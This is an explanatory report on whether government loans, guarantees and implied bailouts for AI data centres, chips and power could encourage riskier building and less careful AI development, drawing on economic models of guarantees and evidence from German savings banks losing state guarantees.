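# Moral Hazard When Governments Underwrite AI Infrastructure

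## What it means for a government to underwrite AI infrastructure

Underwriting a project means accepting part of its possible losses. Governments now do this for some of the data centres where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, the chips inside them, and the power plants and transmission lines that supply them. They lend money, guarantee loans, buy shares and promise to purchase what a project makes. Some investors also expect a rescue that no law or contract promises. Economists have long worried that people take less care when someone else will pay for their mistakes. For AI developers (the companies that train leading models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), the question is whether public support, or the hope of it, leads them to build and release systems faster and less carefully than they otherwise would.

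Companies spend very large sums on AI infrastructure, most of it before the revenue arrives. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect $720 billion to $740 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, so there is real demand. Yet Amazon's free cash flow, the cash that remains after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Morgan Stanley analysts, cited in West's (2026) testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, project that big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through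 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. Much of the rest will have to come from debt markets, including blue-chip bonds, junk debt and private credit, according to Bloomberg's *AI’s $3 Trillion Build-Out Spurs Debt Boom and Creates New Risk* (2026).

Officials also describe the build-out as vital to the state. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which includes AI data centres and their power lines in plans for technologies "essential to national security". In April 2026 he determined, in the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), that large-scale energy infrastructure of every kind is essential to national defence. Because the industry is huge, increasingly indebted and vital in the eyes of officials, lenders have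 some reason to think the government would step in. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, suggested that investors may be betting on a repeat of the 2008 bank rescues and urged Congress to rule one out.

### Four terms

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else will bear part of the loss. A homeowner, for example, may guard against fire less carefully after buying fire insurance. The economist Paul Krugman, whose definition appears in Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Hazard*, applies the term to any situation in which one person chooses the risk and another bears the loss if things go badly. Such a situation gives people an opportunity to be careless, but whether they take it is an empirical question.

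A loan guarantee is a promise by a third party to repay a lender if the borrower does not. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act, a guarantee can cover "all or a part" of the principal or interest, so the lender may still have something to lose. If a power company defaults on $300 million and the government has guaranteed 80% of the debt, the government pays the bank $240 million and the bank bears the other $60 million.

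An implicit guarantee is a rescue that lenders or owners expect even though no law or contract promises it. For example, federal insurance covers US bank accounts up to $250,000, and covers more only if the bank's failure threatens the whole financial system (Fortune, 2023). A depositor who keeps $1 million in one bank because she expects regulators to find such a threat is relying on an implicit guarantee for the other $750,000.

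A firm is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect a government to prevent it. The standard example is a bank whose default would bring down other banks. The failure of a critical AI provider could do a different kind of damage by interrupting services that rely on it. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* reports that about half of the National Health Service's hospital trusts in England have AI tools that help to read chest X-rays, and that 86% of British financial firms report using AI. The wider economy could also suffer. Weeks after OpenAI's finance chief floated and then withdrew the idea of a federal "backstop", the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that a reversal of AI investment "would risk recession". The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* interprets his remark as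 preparation for a bailout. Sacks did not promise anyone money, but his remark gives a reason to expect some, and some Wall Street investors and analysts do anticipate a government backstop if funding conditions turn sharply worse, according to Dow Jones' *The Debt-Fueled AI Build-Out May Already be Too Big to Fail*.

### Whom each kind of support protects

In a hypothetical example, a company builds a data centre for $1 billion, using $200 million of its owners' money and an $800 million loan. Demand is lower than expected, and the centre sells for $500 million. The lender has first claim on the proceeds, so the owners lose their $200 million and the lender loses $300 million. The table shows how support would redistribute that loss, excluding interest and fees.

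| Support (amounts in $ millions) | Owners lose | Private lender loses | Government loses | Cost to government if the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct government loan of 800 | 200 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Guarantee of the whole private loan | 200 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Government buys 100 of new shares; loan falls to 700 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 0, and it shares the profit |
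| Tax credit of 250; loan falls to 550 | 200 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
| Government commits to buy the output at full cost | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Rescue that repays lenders only | 200 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Rescue that spares the owners as well | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

With a direct loan the government is the lender, so there is no private lender to protect. The owners gain if the interest rate is lower than a bank would charge, but they still lose their stake before the government loses money. In July 2026 the Energy Department approved a $3.26 billion loan for roughly 100 transmission projects in Texas to meet demand from data centres (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). Washington had earlier made 30-year, low-interest loans to the transcontinental railways, which then issued private bonds secured on the same assets (Brookings, 2025, *OpenAI floats federal support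 for AI infrastructure*).

A loan guarantee also moves the loss from a default to the government, but a private lender still makes the loan. That lender chooses the borrower and would normally monitor it. It has little reason to do either well when the government will repay the loan if the borrower defaults.

A government that buys an equity stake shares losses and gains with the other owners. If the company issues new shares, the money they raise also absorbs losses before lenders do. In August 2025, the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chip maker Intel, one of many measures Chen surveys in *The Big AI State*.

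Owners receive a tax credit for building, whatever happens afterwards. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, arguing that this would lower the effective cost of capital. Chen adds two less visible subsidies of the same type: immediate tax write-offs for new equipment and a tariff exemption for computer equipment. The exemption cost the Treasury an estimated $19 billion in 2025.

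In a purchase commitment, a buyer agrees in advance to take a product for a set period. This secures the seller's revenue and protects both its owners and its lenders from a fall in demand, but the buyer may end up paying for something it does not need. The executive order of July 2025 lists such contracts, as "offtake agreements", among the forms of aid that federal agencies could offer to data centres.

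Liability relief, which limits what people can claim from a company that harms them, is not in the table because it concerns a different loss. It benefits the company's owners and also its lenders, since a large damages award could bankrupt the borrower. The people harmed bear the loss unless the state compensates them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a paper on AI harms that cross borders, raises the objection that state-backed compensation lets companies keep their profits while the public absorbs the losses.

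A government that steps in after a company gets into trouble can choose whom to protect. It can repay lenders, preserve the owners' shares, or pay only to keep a service running for customers while the owners lose everything. Hospitals that depend on an AI provider need only the continued service. Even an improvised rescue may change later behaviour, because people remember it. The Richmond Fed recounts that the economist Allan Meltzer made this argument about repeated international aid to Mexico, writing that without bailouts the country would learn to run better policies.

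Governments can also leave a risk with customers, with no public money involved. Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*, describes how this happens in PJM, the electricity market that serves 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. PJM pays power plants up to three years ahead to be available, based on forecast demand. Its independent monitor calculated that data centres accounted for about $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion raised in the auction for 2027/2028, and that $6.2 billion of this came from expected new demand. The estimate is rough, since it largely holds the supply of power fixed and a price floor limits how far modelled prices can fall. But if some of the expected data centres never open, customers will still have paid for the capacity bought to serve those sites. Large technology companies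 pledged at the White House in March 2026 to pay the full cost of the power infrastructure they need. Sofi observes that no single regulator has authority over both the wholesale market and the retail bills through which the cost would reach households.

### Overbuilding without moral hazard

Any subsidy can cause too much building, even if it makes no one more reckless. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion and its owners expect it to earn $900 million in today's money. They will not build it. With a $250 million tax credit, they will, because they now pay $750 million for the same $900 million. Unless the centre benefits other people, the country spends $100 million more than it gets back. But the owners receive the credit whether the centre succeeds or fails, so they have as much reason as before to avoid losing the money they put in.

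Grants work the same way. The Energy Department's award of nearly $2 billion to 31 power-grid projects (PBS News, *Energy Department will spend nearly $2 billion to squeeze more electricity*, 2026) need not depend on anything going wrong. A guarantee, by contrast, pays out only on failure, so it is worth most to the riskiest borrowers (economists treat it as a kind of option). Low-interest government loans combine the two, since the low rate is a subsidy and the government's exposure to default protects against failure. If building increases after such a loan programme begins, a researcher still has to check whether the additional projects are riskier.

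### Four links, and what could test them

The argument from public support to careless AI development has four links. Each could fail while the others hold.

1. **Support exists, or people expect it.** Statutes, loan agreements and budget records can settle whether support exists. Expectations are harder to observe. Interviews and press quotations help a little, but bond prices are better evidence, because investors lose money if they are wrong. If lenders charge a firm less than its finances justify, and the gap narrows when officials rule out a rescue, they were probably counting on one.

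2. **Support changes the price or amount of finance.** The useful comparison is between similar borrowers with and without protection, or the same borrowers before and after a government adds or withdraws it. Chen doubts that AI data centres lack capital at all, and argues that federal aid mainly makes investors' returns more certain. President Trump's determination of April 2026, by contrast, blames "financing risks" for holding back energy projects. Both could be right, since a technology giant and the developer of a power plant borrow on very different terms. Free cash flow at the four largest spenders has also fallen by 70% in a year, by Fitzgerald's figures, so capital may not stay as easy to find as it was.

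3. **Cheaper finance leads to more building.** Here the difficulty is to know what companies would have built anyway. Projects that narrowly won support can be compared with projects that narrowly missed it. Physical shortages matter too. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, while its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. A company held up in this way may not build any more because its loans become cheaper.

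4. **More building, or protected owners, means less caution.** Caution has to mean something observable: time and money spent on testing, delayed or limited releases, security measures. The evidence would be a change in these when a company's financial protection changes, with competition and technical progress taken into account. The effect could run the other way, since a company short of money may cut its safety work first.

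### Financial risk and safety risk

Financial risk is the chance that companies build capacity that does not pay for itself, and safety risk is the chance that they deploy systems that cause harm. Either can occur without the other, though much of the public argument treats them as one. An empty data centre ruins its investors and may raise electricity bills, but no dangerous model runs in it. A profitable developer with no debt can release a model that helps criminals break into computer networks. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper on what governments should do if the boom ends, explicitly limits itself to crises of over-investment and sets aside mass job loss and national security incidents.

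A government may also respond in opposite ways to a slump and to a serious AI accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines charity hazard, the reduced care that comes from expecting government relief after a disaster. It finds that charity hazard in frontier AI requires at least a catastrophe large enough to force an emergency response and an industry so important that the government would prop it up afterwards. But a serious accident might instead bring a regulatory backlash, and a developer that expects punishment has less reason to be careless. Investors who count on help in a slump, when nobody has been hurt, cannot assume the same help after an accident that the public blames on the company.

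Liability connects the two risks. Schiff lists damages for what AI agents do "in the wild" among the dangers facing heavily indebted companies. A developer that had to pay such damages might default, so a lender without protection would have a reason to ask about safety before lending. A guarantee would weaken that reason. How much this matters depends on who receives the support, which is often a company with no say over AI models. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* cites federal backing for a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to supply power for Microsoft's data centres. That loan could make AI less safe only if it changed the price or quantity of electricity and Microsoft or its customers behaved differently as a result.

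## What economic theory predicts about guarantees and risk

A put option gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. On its last day, an option to sell a share at $50 is worthless if the share trades at $60, but worth $20 if the share has fallen to $30. Merton's *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (1977) treats a guarantee as a put option. If a company's assets are worth less than its debt when the debt falls due, the lender can pass the claim to the guarantor and collect the full amount. The guarantor pays the lender, but the borrower gets most of the benefit, because lenders competing to make a riskless loan will charge little interest.

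The option is worth more when the company has more debt, and when the value of its assets is more volatile (likely to move a long way up or down). If interest and dividends are left out, the formula is

P = D × N(−d₂) − A × N(−d₁)

where P is the value of the guarantee, D the debt, A the value of the assets today and N the cumulative normal distribution, which turns d₁ and d₂ into probabilities. With σ for yearly volatility and T for the years until the debt is due, d₁ = [ln(A/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. The first term is the debt multiplied by the chance that the assets will not cover it. The second is what the guarantor can expect to recover from the assets.

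If a company has assets of 100 and owes 90 in a year, a guarantee of its debt is worth about 3.6 when the volatility of its assets is 20% and about 10.6 when it is 40%. If the company owes 60 instead, the guarantee is worth 0.03 at the lower volatility and 1.5 at the higher. Owners who receive a free guarantee can therefore make it more valuable by borrowing more or by choosing riskier assets, and the guarantor bears the cost.

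*How Much Would It Cost to Guarantee Debt for All Publicly Traded US Corporations?* (Miller, 2024) applied this method to listed companies from 1971 to 2022. Insuring all their debt for a year would have cost about $6 billion in the median quarter, but $983 billion, or 6.6% of GDP, in the first quarter of 2009. Banks and other financial firms accounted for 85 of the 100 largest estimates for individual companies. Relative to the value of companies' shares, however, the average cost was highest in telecommunications, at 13%, against 4% across all industries. These are prices for a hypothetical insurance policy, and a high price does not mean that a company would be rescued. But they show how a government could issue guarantees in a calm year, when they look almost free, and have a very large liability two years later.

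### When a guarantee makes the gamble pay

Suppose a project costs 100, and its owners put in 10 and borrow 90. There is no interest, and everyone cares only about average outcomes. The owners can build a safe version, which pays 108, or a risky version, which pays 160 or 40 with equal odds. The risky version pays 100 on average, which just covers its cost, so the country is better off with the safe one.

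Without a guarantee, lenders who see the owners choose the risky version will demand a repayment of 140. Half the time they will get it, and half the time they will get only the 40 that the project pays, for an average of 90, the amount they lent. The owners keep 20 when the project succeeds and nothing when it fails, for an average of 10. They also put in 10, so their net gain is 0. The safe version leaves them 18 after repaying 90, a net gain of 8, so they choose the safe version.

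If the government guarantees the whole debt for free, lenders ask for only 90 whichever version the owners build. The owners keep 70 half the time from the risky version, or 35 on average, for a net gain of 25, so they choose it. The taxpayer pays 50 half the time, for an expected cost of 25. The owners' gain equals the public cost because the risky project creates no value of its own, so their entire gain comes from the guarantee.

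The table changes one assumption at a time. Every row after the first has a free guarantee of the full debt unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Owners' net gain, safe | Owners' net gain, risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 8 | 0 | Safe |
| Free guarantee of the full debt | 8 | 25 | Risky |
| Owners put in 50 and borrow 50 | 8 | 5 | Safe |
| Guarantee covers 10% of the shortfall | 8 | 4.5 | Safe |
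| Guarantee covers 50% of the shortfall | 8 | 16.7 | Risky |
| Flat fee of 5 | 3 | 20 | Risky |
| Fee equal to the expected cost | 8 | 0 | Safe |
| Failure also destroys future profits worth 40 | 8 | 5 | Safe |

With a full guarantee, the owners prefer the gamble only if debt exceeds 56. Below that level, they have so much of their own money in the project that the guarantee cannot make up for the 8 they would lose by switching from the safe version.

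Even a partial guarantee can lead owners to gamble. With debt of 90, they prefer the gamble once the guarantee covers more than about 19% of the shortfall (the gap between what the company owes and what the project pays). At that threshold, lenders would still bear about four-fifths of the shortfall and charge a high rate, but that would not deter the owners.

A flat fee of 5 reduces the profit from both versions equally, so it raises money without changing the decision. A fee equal to the expected cost is 25 for the risky version and nothing for the safe one, which takes away exactly what the owners would have gained by gambling. But the government can charge this fee only if it knows which version the company is building.

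### When lenders cannot see the risk

In the example, lenders knew which version they were financing. If they do not know, and ask for 90 because they believe the project is safe, the owners can switch to the risky version and net 25 at the lenders' expense. Lenders who foresee this will demand 140, which the safe version cannot repay, so the owners have no reason to build the safe version. They choose the risky one with or without a guarantee, but the guarantee raises their net gain from 0 to 25 and so gives them more reason to build at all.

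A guarantee can even make a borrower more careful, according to *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* (Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2016). In the paper's model, a bank chooses how much effort to put into monitoring its loans. Some of its lenders can observe that effort and adjust their interest rate, while the rest charge a rate based on the effort they expect. A guarantee weakens the discipline that the informed lenders impose. But it also makes debt cheaper, so the owners keep more of the profit when the bank succeeds and have more reason to make it succeed. The guarantee increases risk only if informed lenders hold enough of the debt.

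Both effects appear in a variation on the example. Suppose only the risky version is available, and good management would raise its chance of success from 50% to 60%.

- **Hidden effort that costs the owners 5.** Without a guarantee, lenders demand at least 123 even if they expect good management. The owners keep at most 37 from a success, so ten extra percentage points are worth 3.7 to them, and they do not bother. With a guarantee they keep 70, the extra chance is worth 7, and they make the effort.
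- **Visible effort that costs the owners 9.** Without a guarantee, good management earns the owners a lower interest rate as well as a better chance of success. Together these are worth 12, so they make the effort. With a guarantee the rate is the same either way, the effort is worth only 7, and they stop.

Management here means attention to commercial success. Testing an AI system for dangers is a different kind of effort because it often protects people who are neither owners nor lenders.

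Cordella and colleagues also reach two results that do not depend on what lenders can see. If a bank can choose how much it borrows, a guarantee always leads it to borrow more and take more risk. Owners normally put in their own money partly to reassure lenders and get a lower interest rate, but guaranteed lenders need no reassurance. A promise to rescue shareholders as well as lenders also always increases risk-taking, because it insures the people who choose the risk.

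It is uncertain how far this applies to AI infrastructure. Cordella and colleagues think their model could apply to large companies outside finance, which are often opaque and sometimes get rescued. They also note that banks can change their risks unusually quickly. A data centre cannot change its risks as quickly, and a lender can inspect the site, the contracts and the tenant before it lends, so a guarantee may replace lenders who would have done real checking. An AI developer's general borrowing is harder to judge, because lenders may know little about how it will spend the money. Non-financial companies also do not face the capital rules that limit bank borrowing, so the result for borrowers who freely choose their level of debt is probably more relevant to them, unless a loan contract limits how much they can borrow.

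### Future profits as a reason for caution

In the example so far, the owners risk only the 10 they put in. A company with good prospects has more to lose, because failure also ends its future profits. Economists call the value of those profits the company's charter value, after the charter, or licence, that allows a bank to operate. If failure would destroy future profits worth 40, the risky version costs the owners another 20 on average. Their net gain from it falls from 25 to 5, so they choose the safe version despite the full guarantee. They would do the same whenever the future profits at stake were worth more than 34.

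Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why US deposit insurance seemed to work well for most of its first fifty years and then ran into trouble in the 1980s. He hypothesized that growing competition had reduced banks' charter values, and that banks responded by holding riskier assets and less capital. Later evidence is mixed. Hakenes and Schnabel (2004), in *Banks without Parachutes*, cite cross-country work by Beck, Demirguc-Kunt and Levine, who found fewer banking crises where a few banks dominated, as the theory predicts. But Beck et al. also found more crises where governments restricted entry, even though those restrictions should have raised charter values.

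A guarantee can add to charter value because it lowers a company's borrowing costs for as long as the company survives, giving the owners more to lose if it fails. Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999), in *Bank Bailouts*, showed that this effect can outweigh moral hazard if the central bank commits in advance to rescue banks only in certain circumstances, such as a severe economic shock. Suppose the company's future profits are worth 40, but there is a one in four chance that a later slump will destroy it however well it is run. Those profits are now worth only 30, which is below 34, so the owners gamble. If the government promises to save the company and its owners only in such a slump, the profits are worth 40 again and the owners choose safety.

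Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014) make a similar argument about contagion in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*. A bank that expects other banks' failures to bring it down has less reason to be prudent, and a rescue that protects it from those failures can restore that reason. The effect is strongest when contagion is likely and the rescue leaves little profit for the bank. In both arguments, the protection covers events outside the company's control. If the government instead rescued the company after its own failed gamble and kept the owners in place, they would lose neither their 10 nor their future profits. The risky version would then net them 30.

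Charter value, the future profits a company would lose by failing, probably varies widely within the AI industry. A developer whose owners expect large profits for many years has a strong reason to survive. A special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to own and borrow against one project, may have no future beyond a single data centre and its lease. The same guarantee would be more likely to encourage the special-purpose vehicle to gamble.

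### Gambling together

A company can also gamble without a written guarantee if it expects the government to rescue everyone at once. Suppose ten companies each face the original choice between the safe and risky versions. Each failure would do 15 of damage to the wider economy. The government could prevent that damage by repaying the lenders, but any rescue would do 110 of harm through lost credibility and badly directed credit, however many companies it saved. The example leaves out the money paid to lenders because it is a transfer. The government would allow seven failures, which would do 105 of damage, but would step in if there were eight, which would do 120.

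If the other nine companies play safe, the government would not rescue the tenth if it failed. Its lenders would demand 140 for the risky version, so it plays safe too and nets 8. If the other nine all bet on the same thing, such as rapid growth in demand for computing, half the time they will all fail together and the government will rescue them. Lenders know this, so they demand only 90. The tenth company then nets 25 if it makes the same bet, compared with 8 if it plays safe.

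This result depends on the companies making the same bet. If all ten gambled on unrelated projects, a company that failed would have only about a 9% chance that seven or more of the others failed too. For its lenders, that chance is worth as much as a guarantee covering 9% of the shortfall, which is less than the 19% required for the gamble.

*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) develops this argument for banks. In its model, banks either hold liquid assets in reserve or borrow short-term to expand, and those that expand need new money in a crisis. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but the cut applies to the whole economy, and it also finances poor projects and encourages the next round of risky borrowing. Those costs are much the same whether few or many banks are in trouble, so a central bank will accept them only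 if many are. The paper therefore calls it "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles", because a bank that takes the same risks as the others can expect help.

As with the ten companies, either of two outcomes can sustain itself. If banks expect the central bank to refuse a rescue, they stay small and hold reserves, so it has no reason to rescue them. Banks that expect a rescue grow large and hold no reserves, which makes rescuing them the central bank's best remaining choice. When banks are bigger and more influential, these expectations can sustain a wider range of rescues. Breaking them up does not help, because the danger comes from the total amount of risk they share.

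Banks in Farhi and Tirole's model prefer to fail when as many others as possible are failing, because that is when they receive help. Investors usually prefer the opposite, an asset that does well when everything else is doing badly.

*Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) argues that banks have a reason to make similar investments, because a regulator is more likely to rescue them if they fail together. A healthy bank can buy a single failed bank and run it well. But when most banks fail, no buyer with the right skills has the money, so the regulator must either rescue the banks or sell them to outsiders who would waste the assets. Banks also have a reason to differ, since a survivor can buy its failed rivals cheaply. Small banks usually can't afford to do this, so they imitate other banks instead. The paper cites work by Jain and Gupta, who found that US regional banks had followed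 24 large banks into lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982.

If the same logic holds for AI, a government is less likely to rescue a failed data-centre company while richer technology firms can buy its buildings and chips, and more likely to do so in a slump that also hurts those firms. Jackson and Pernoud (2020), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, describe how forced sales lower an asset's price and weaken every other firm that holds it, which makes it more dangerous for firms to make the same bet than separate ones.

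Companies can also prepare for a rescue they can predict. *Bailouts in Financial Networks* (2021) assumes that the central bank always picks the rescue that does the most good for its cost. In one example, two banks agree a new debt contract with each other. The new debt raises the cost of the rescue that the central bank would otherwise have chosen, so the central bank chooses one that leaves both banks better off.

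However, similar investments do not prove that anyone expects a rescue. Acharya and Yorulmazer point out that managers may copy one another to protect their reputations, since a mistake that everyone made is easier to excuse. AI companies also depend on the same demand because they sell similar products. To detect collective moral hazard, a researcher would have to find that companies made more similar investments because the expected chance of a rescue rose.

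### Why "no bailout" is hard to believe

The government in the ten-company example would do best to announce that it will never rescue anyone. If the companies believed it, they would all play safe. But suppose they take the risk anyway and all ten fail. Keeping the promise would then cost 150 in damage, while breaking it would cost 110. The companies can work this out before they invest, so the announcement does not change their plans. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best policy before a crisis is no longer the best one during it.

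Governments have repeatedly promised to end bailouts. The Niskanen Center's *Bailouts forever* lists the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, European legislation of 2014 and a statement that year by Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, that new rules for the largest institutions would prevent future bailouts. It argues that markets do not believe these promises. Miller notes that US regulators again protected all depositors after a series of bank failures in the spring of 2023. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, extends the point to AI, arguing that governments cannot credibly deny beforehand their implicit commitment to save critical sectors.

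A law against rescues, of the kind Senator Schiff has urged Congress to pass, could still help if it made rescues costly enough. In the example, a rescue that cost more than 150 would not be worthwhile even after ten failures, and the companies would know that. But Congress can repeal a law in an emergency, and a government can help companies in other ways. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that a government could give a damaged AI industry favourable loans or contracts without bailing out an insolvent company.

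A government can also rescue a company but take most of it away from its owners. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that this can work, because owners who expect to lose their shares would rather survive and buy up their rivals. But owners left with a very small share have little reason to run the company well. This approach is also less effective when lenders expect full repayment. Owners in the ten-company example lose their entire stake in every rescue and still gamble, because they benefit before the rescue, through a lower interest rate.

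### The effect on rivals without a guarantee

A guarantee may change the behaviour of companies that do not have one. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, banks compete for deposits, and one bank is more likely than the others to be rescued. Because its funding is cheaper, it expands. Its demand for deposits pushes up the interest rate every bank pays, so the unprotected banks earn less on each loan. They respond by choosing riskier loans with higher returns, which recovers about half the lost margin. The unprotected banks take more risk whether or not depositors can see what banks are doing. The protected bank takes more risk if depositors can see this, but may take less if they cannot.

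The original example shows why a squeeze has this effect. Suppose a rival has no guarantee and future profits worth 40. Its lenders have agreed to a repayment of 90, trusting that the owners have too much to lose to gamble. They are right at first, because the safe version nets the owners 8 and the risky one 5. Then a guaranteed competitor expands and cuts the rival's future profits to 30. The risky version now nets 10, so the owners switch to it, and private lenders bear the loss. A study that looked only at the guaranteed company would miss this.

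In AI, cheap public finance for one company could reduce its rivals' profits by raising the price of chips, power and engineers, or by lowering the price of computing. Higher input prices seem more likely while demand exceeds supply. If the guarantee instead supported power lines or chip factories that every company could use, it might lower rivals' costs and raise their profits.

### Why the net effect has to be measured

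In these models, a guarantee should lead a company to take more risk if it weakens lenders' discipline, but less if it raises the company's future profits. *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* (Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel, 2010) tested these predictions on more than 5,000 banks in 30 countries, using data from 2003. It estimated each bank's chance of a rescue, mainly from a credit-rating agency's support ratings, and the share of its market held by protected competitors, then related both to the bank's risk. Banks took significantly more risk when protected competitors held a larger share of their market. The protected banks themselves did not take significantly more risk, except for those in public ownership.

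That comparison covers different banks at one point in time, so the protected banks may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not see. Studying what happens when a guarantee changes is a stronger test, and it can produce a different result. German savings banks took less risk after they lost their state guarantees, according to a column on VoxEU.

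## What happened when bank guarantees were added or removed

Bank guarantees rarely change when little else is changing. Governments usually introduce them during a crisis, when banks would change their lending anyway. The best exception is Germany, where savings banks lost a guarantee in a fairly calm period because private competitors had complained that it was an unfair subsidy.

### German savings banks after 2001

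Local governments own Germany's savings banks, which lend mostly to local households and small firms. Public guarantees used to cover all the banks' debts, and their owners had to give them enough capital to keep operating, so they could not legally become insolvent. A decision on 17 July 2001 ended this arrangement. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, attribute the decision to a lawsuit. Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, give a more detailed history, describing a compromise that followed a European Commission investigation. In both accounts, the cause lay outside the banks' own finances, which makes the case useful for studying the effects of removing guarantees.

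Gropp and colleagues compared 452 savings banks with 877 other German banks, using data from before and after the decision. They concluded that the savings banks cut off their riskiest borrowers and that the other banks did not. Their working paper, *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (2010), has the most complete figures and also follows 87,702 of the savings banks' business customers from 1996 to 2006. It gives each customer a safety score, a weighted sum of five accounting ratios such as profits to assets.

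After the guarantees ended, the average customer's score rose by 7.5%. The average loan shrank by about €100,000, or 17.2%, and the interest margin rose by 46 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Safer customers would normally pay less, so the higher margin suggests the banks had been charging too little for risk. Scores improved by 0.49 points among new customers and 0.13 among existing ones, against an average of about 2.5, so the banks changed mainly by choosing new customers more carefully. The typical accepted borrower became stronger even though Germany's recession in 2002 and 2003 should have weakened the typical applicant.

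The published article's abstract no longer gives the three percentages, so they are best treated as estimates from an earlier version. Houben's (2014) digest of the article confirms the direction of all three changes. The percentages compare savings banks only with themselves before and after 2001, so other changes in those years could have contributed to the differences. The comparison with other banks addresses this problem but uses cruder data, because the researchers could not link those banks to their customers.

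| Measure | Savings banks, before → after | Other banks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own safety score (logarithm) | 3.18 → 3.68 | 4.26 → 3.62 |
| Volatility of return on assets | 0.23% → 0.16% | 0.14% → 0.29% |
| Capital as a share of assets | 4.3% → 5.2% | 5.7% → 6.4% |
| Interest on bonds above the riskless rate (basis points) | 45 → 51 | 108 → 106 |

The score in the first row shows how far a bank's profits would have to fall, relative to their usual swings, before losses wiped out its capital. Savings banks became safer on this measure and the other banks became riskier, until the two groups looked much alike. More than half of this relative change came from the other banks. They may be a poor comparison group, because they competed for the same business customers and may have taken on some of the risky firms that savings banks turned away. If so, ending the guarantee moved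 some risk to other lenders instead of removing it. Calculating the score also requires several years of profit data, so the researchers could not formally check whether the two groups had been moving in parallel before 2001.

A comparison among the savings banks avoids this problem. The banks with the riskiest customers before 2001 had presumably gained most from the guarantee. Their customers' average score rose by 0.29 afterwards, compared with 0.08 at the safer savings banks. Some of that gap could be regression to the mean, because banks with unusually weak customers in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next. However, the two groups had followed similar trends from 1996 to 2000.

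The evidence on lenders is weaker. Interest on savings banks' bonds rose by only six basis points in the twelve weeks after the announcement. Even that rise is puzzling, because debt issued before the decision kept its guarantee and should not have become riskier. The savings banks' funding choices are more informative. These banks came to rely more on insured deposits and less on debt whose price responds to risk, while the other banks made no such shift.

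The guarantee also seems to have helped weak companies survive. *Public Bank Guarantees and Allocative Efficiency* (Gropp, Guettler and Saadi, 2015) compared firms that borrowed only from savings banks with firms of similar size that got less than a tenth of their loans from them. While the guarantee lasted, poorly performing firms that depended on savings banks invested more and increased their sales faster than they did without it. Fewer firms closed and fewer new ones opened. The researchers infer that careless lending kept inefficient firms in business and may have kept better ones out, though they did not measure the effect on economic growth. If something similar happened in AI, public credit would keep weak data-centre companies in business, using chips and power that stronger rivals could have used better.

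### The same decision, the opposite response

The Landesbanken, large regional banks owned by Germany's states and savings banks, lost the same guarantee on the same day. They responded by taking more risk. Fischer and colleagues studied 1,578 loans made to German companies between 1997 and 2008, nearly all syndicated (shared among several lenders). A Landesbank had led or co-led about a quarter of the loans.

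Before July 2001, companies that borrowed from Landesbanken were about as safe as those that borrowed from other banks. Afterwards, the average safety score of Landesbanken borrowers fell by about half a point relative to other banks' borrowers. This score uses a somewhat different scale from the one used for savings banks. Landesbanken did not raise their interest margins in these years as other banks did, which left a gap of 54 basis points. They also kept a larger share of each loan on their own books, so they were not simply passing the risk to other lenders. Over the next three years, their borrowers' finances deteriorated more than those of other banks' borrowers.

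Fischer and colleagues attribute this to timing. The announcement immediately reduced the Landesbanken's charter value, which gave them less reason to be cautious. But their lenders had no reason to watch them more closely yet, because new debt issued before July 2005 was still guaranteed if it fell due by the end of 2015. The banks issued large amounts of guaranteed bonds in those four years and needed to invest the money. Besides lending to riskier companies, they sponsored investment vehicles that bought mortgage-backed securities with short-term borrowing. Seven Landesbanken sponsored an average of 7% of the global market for this kind of debt.

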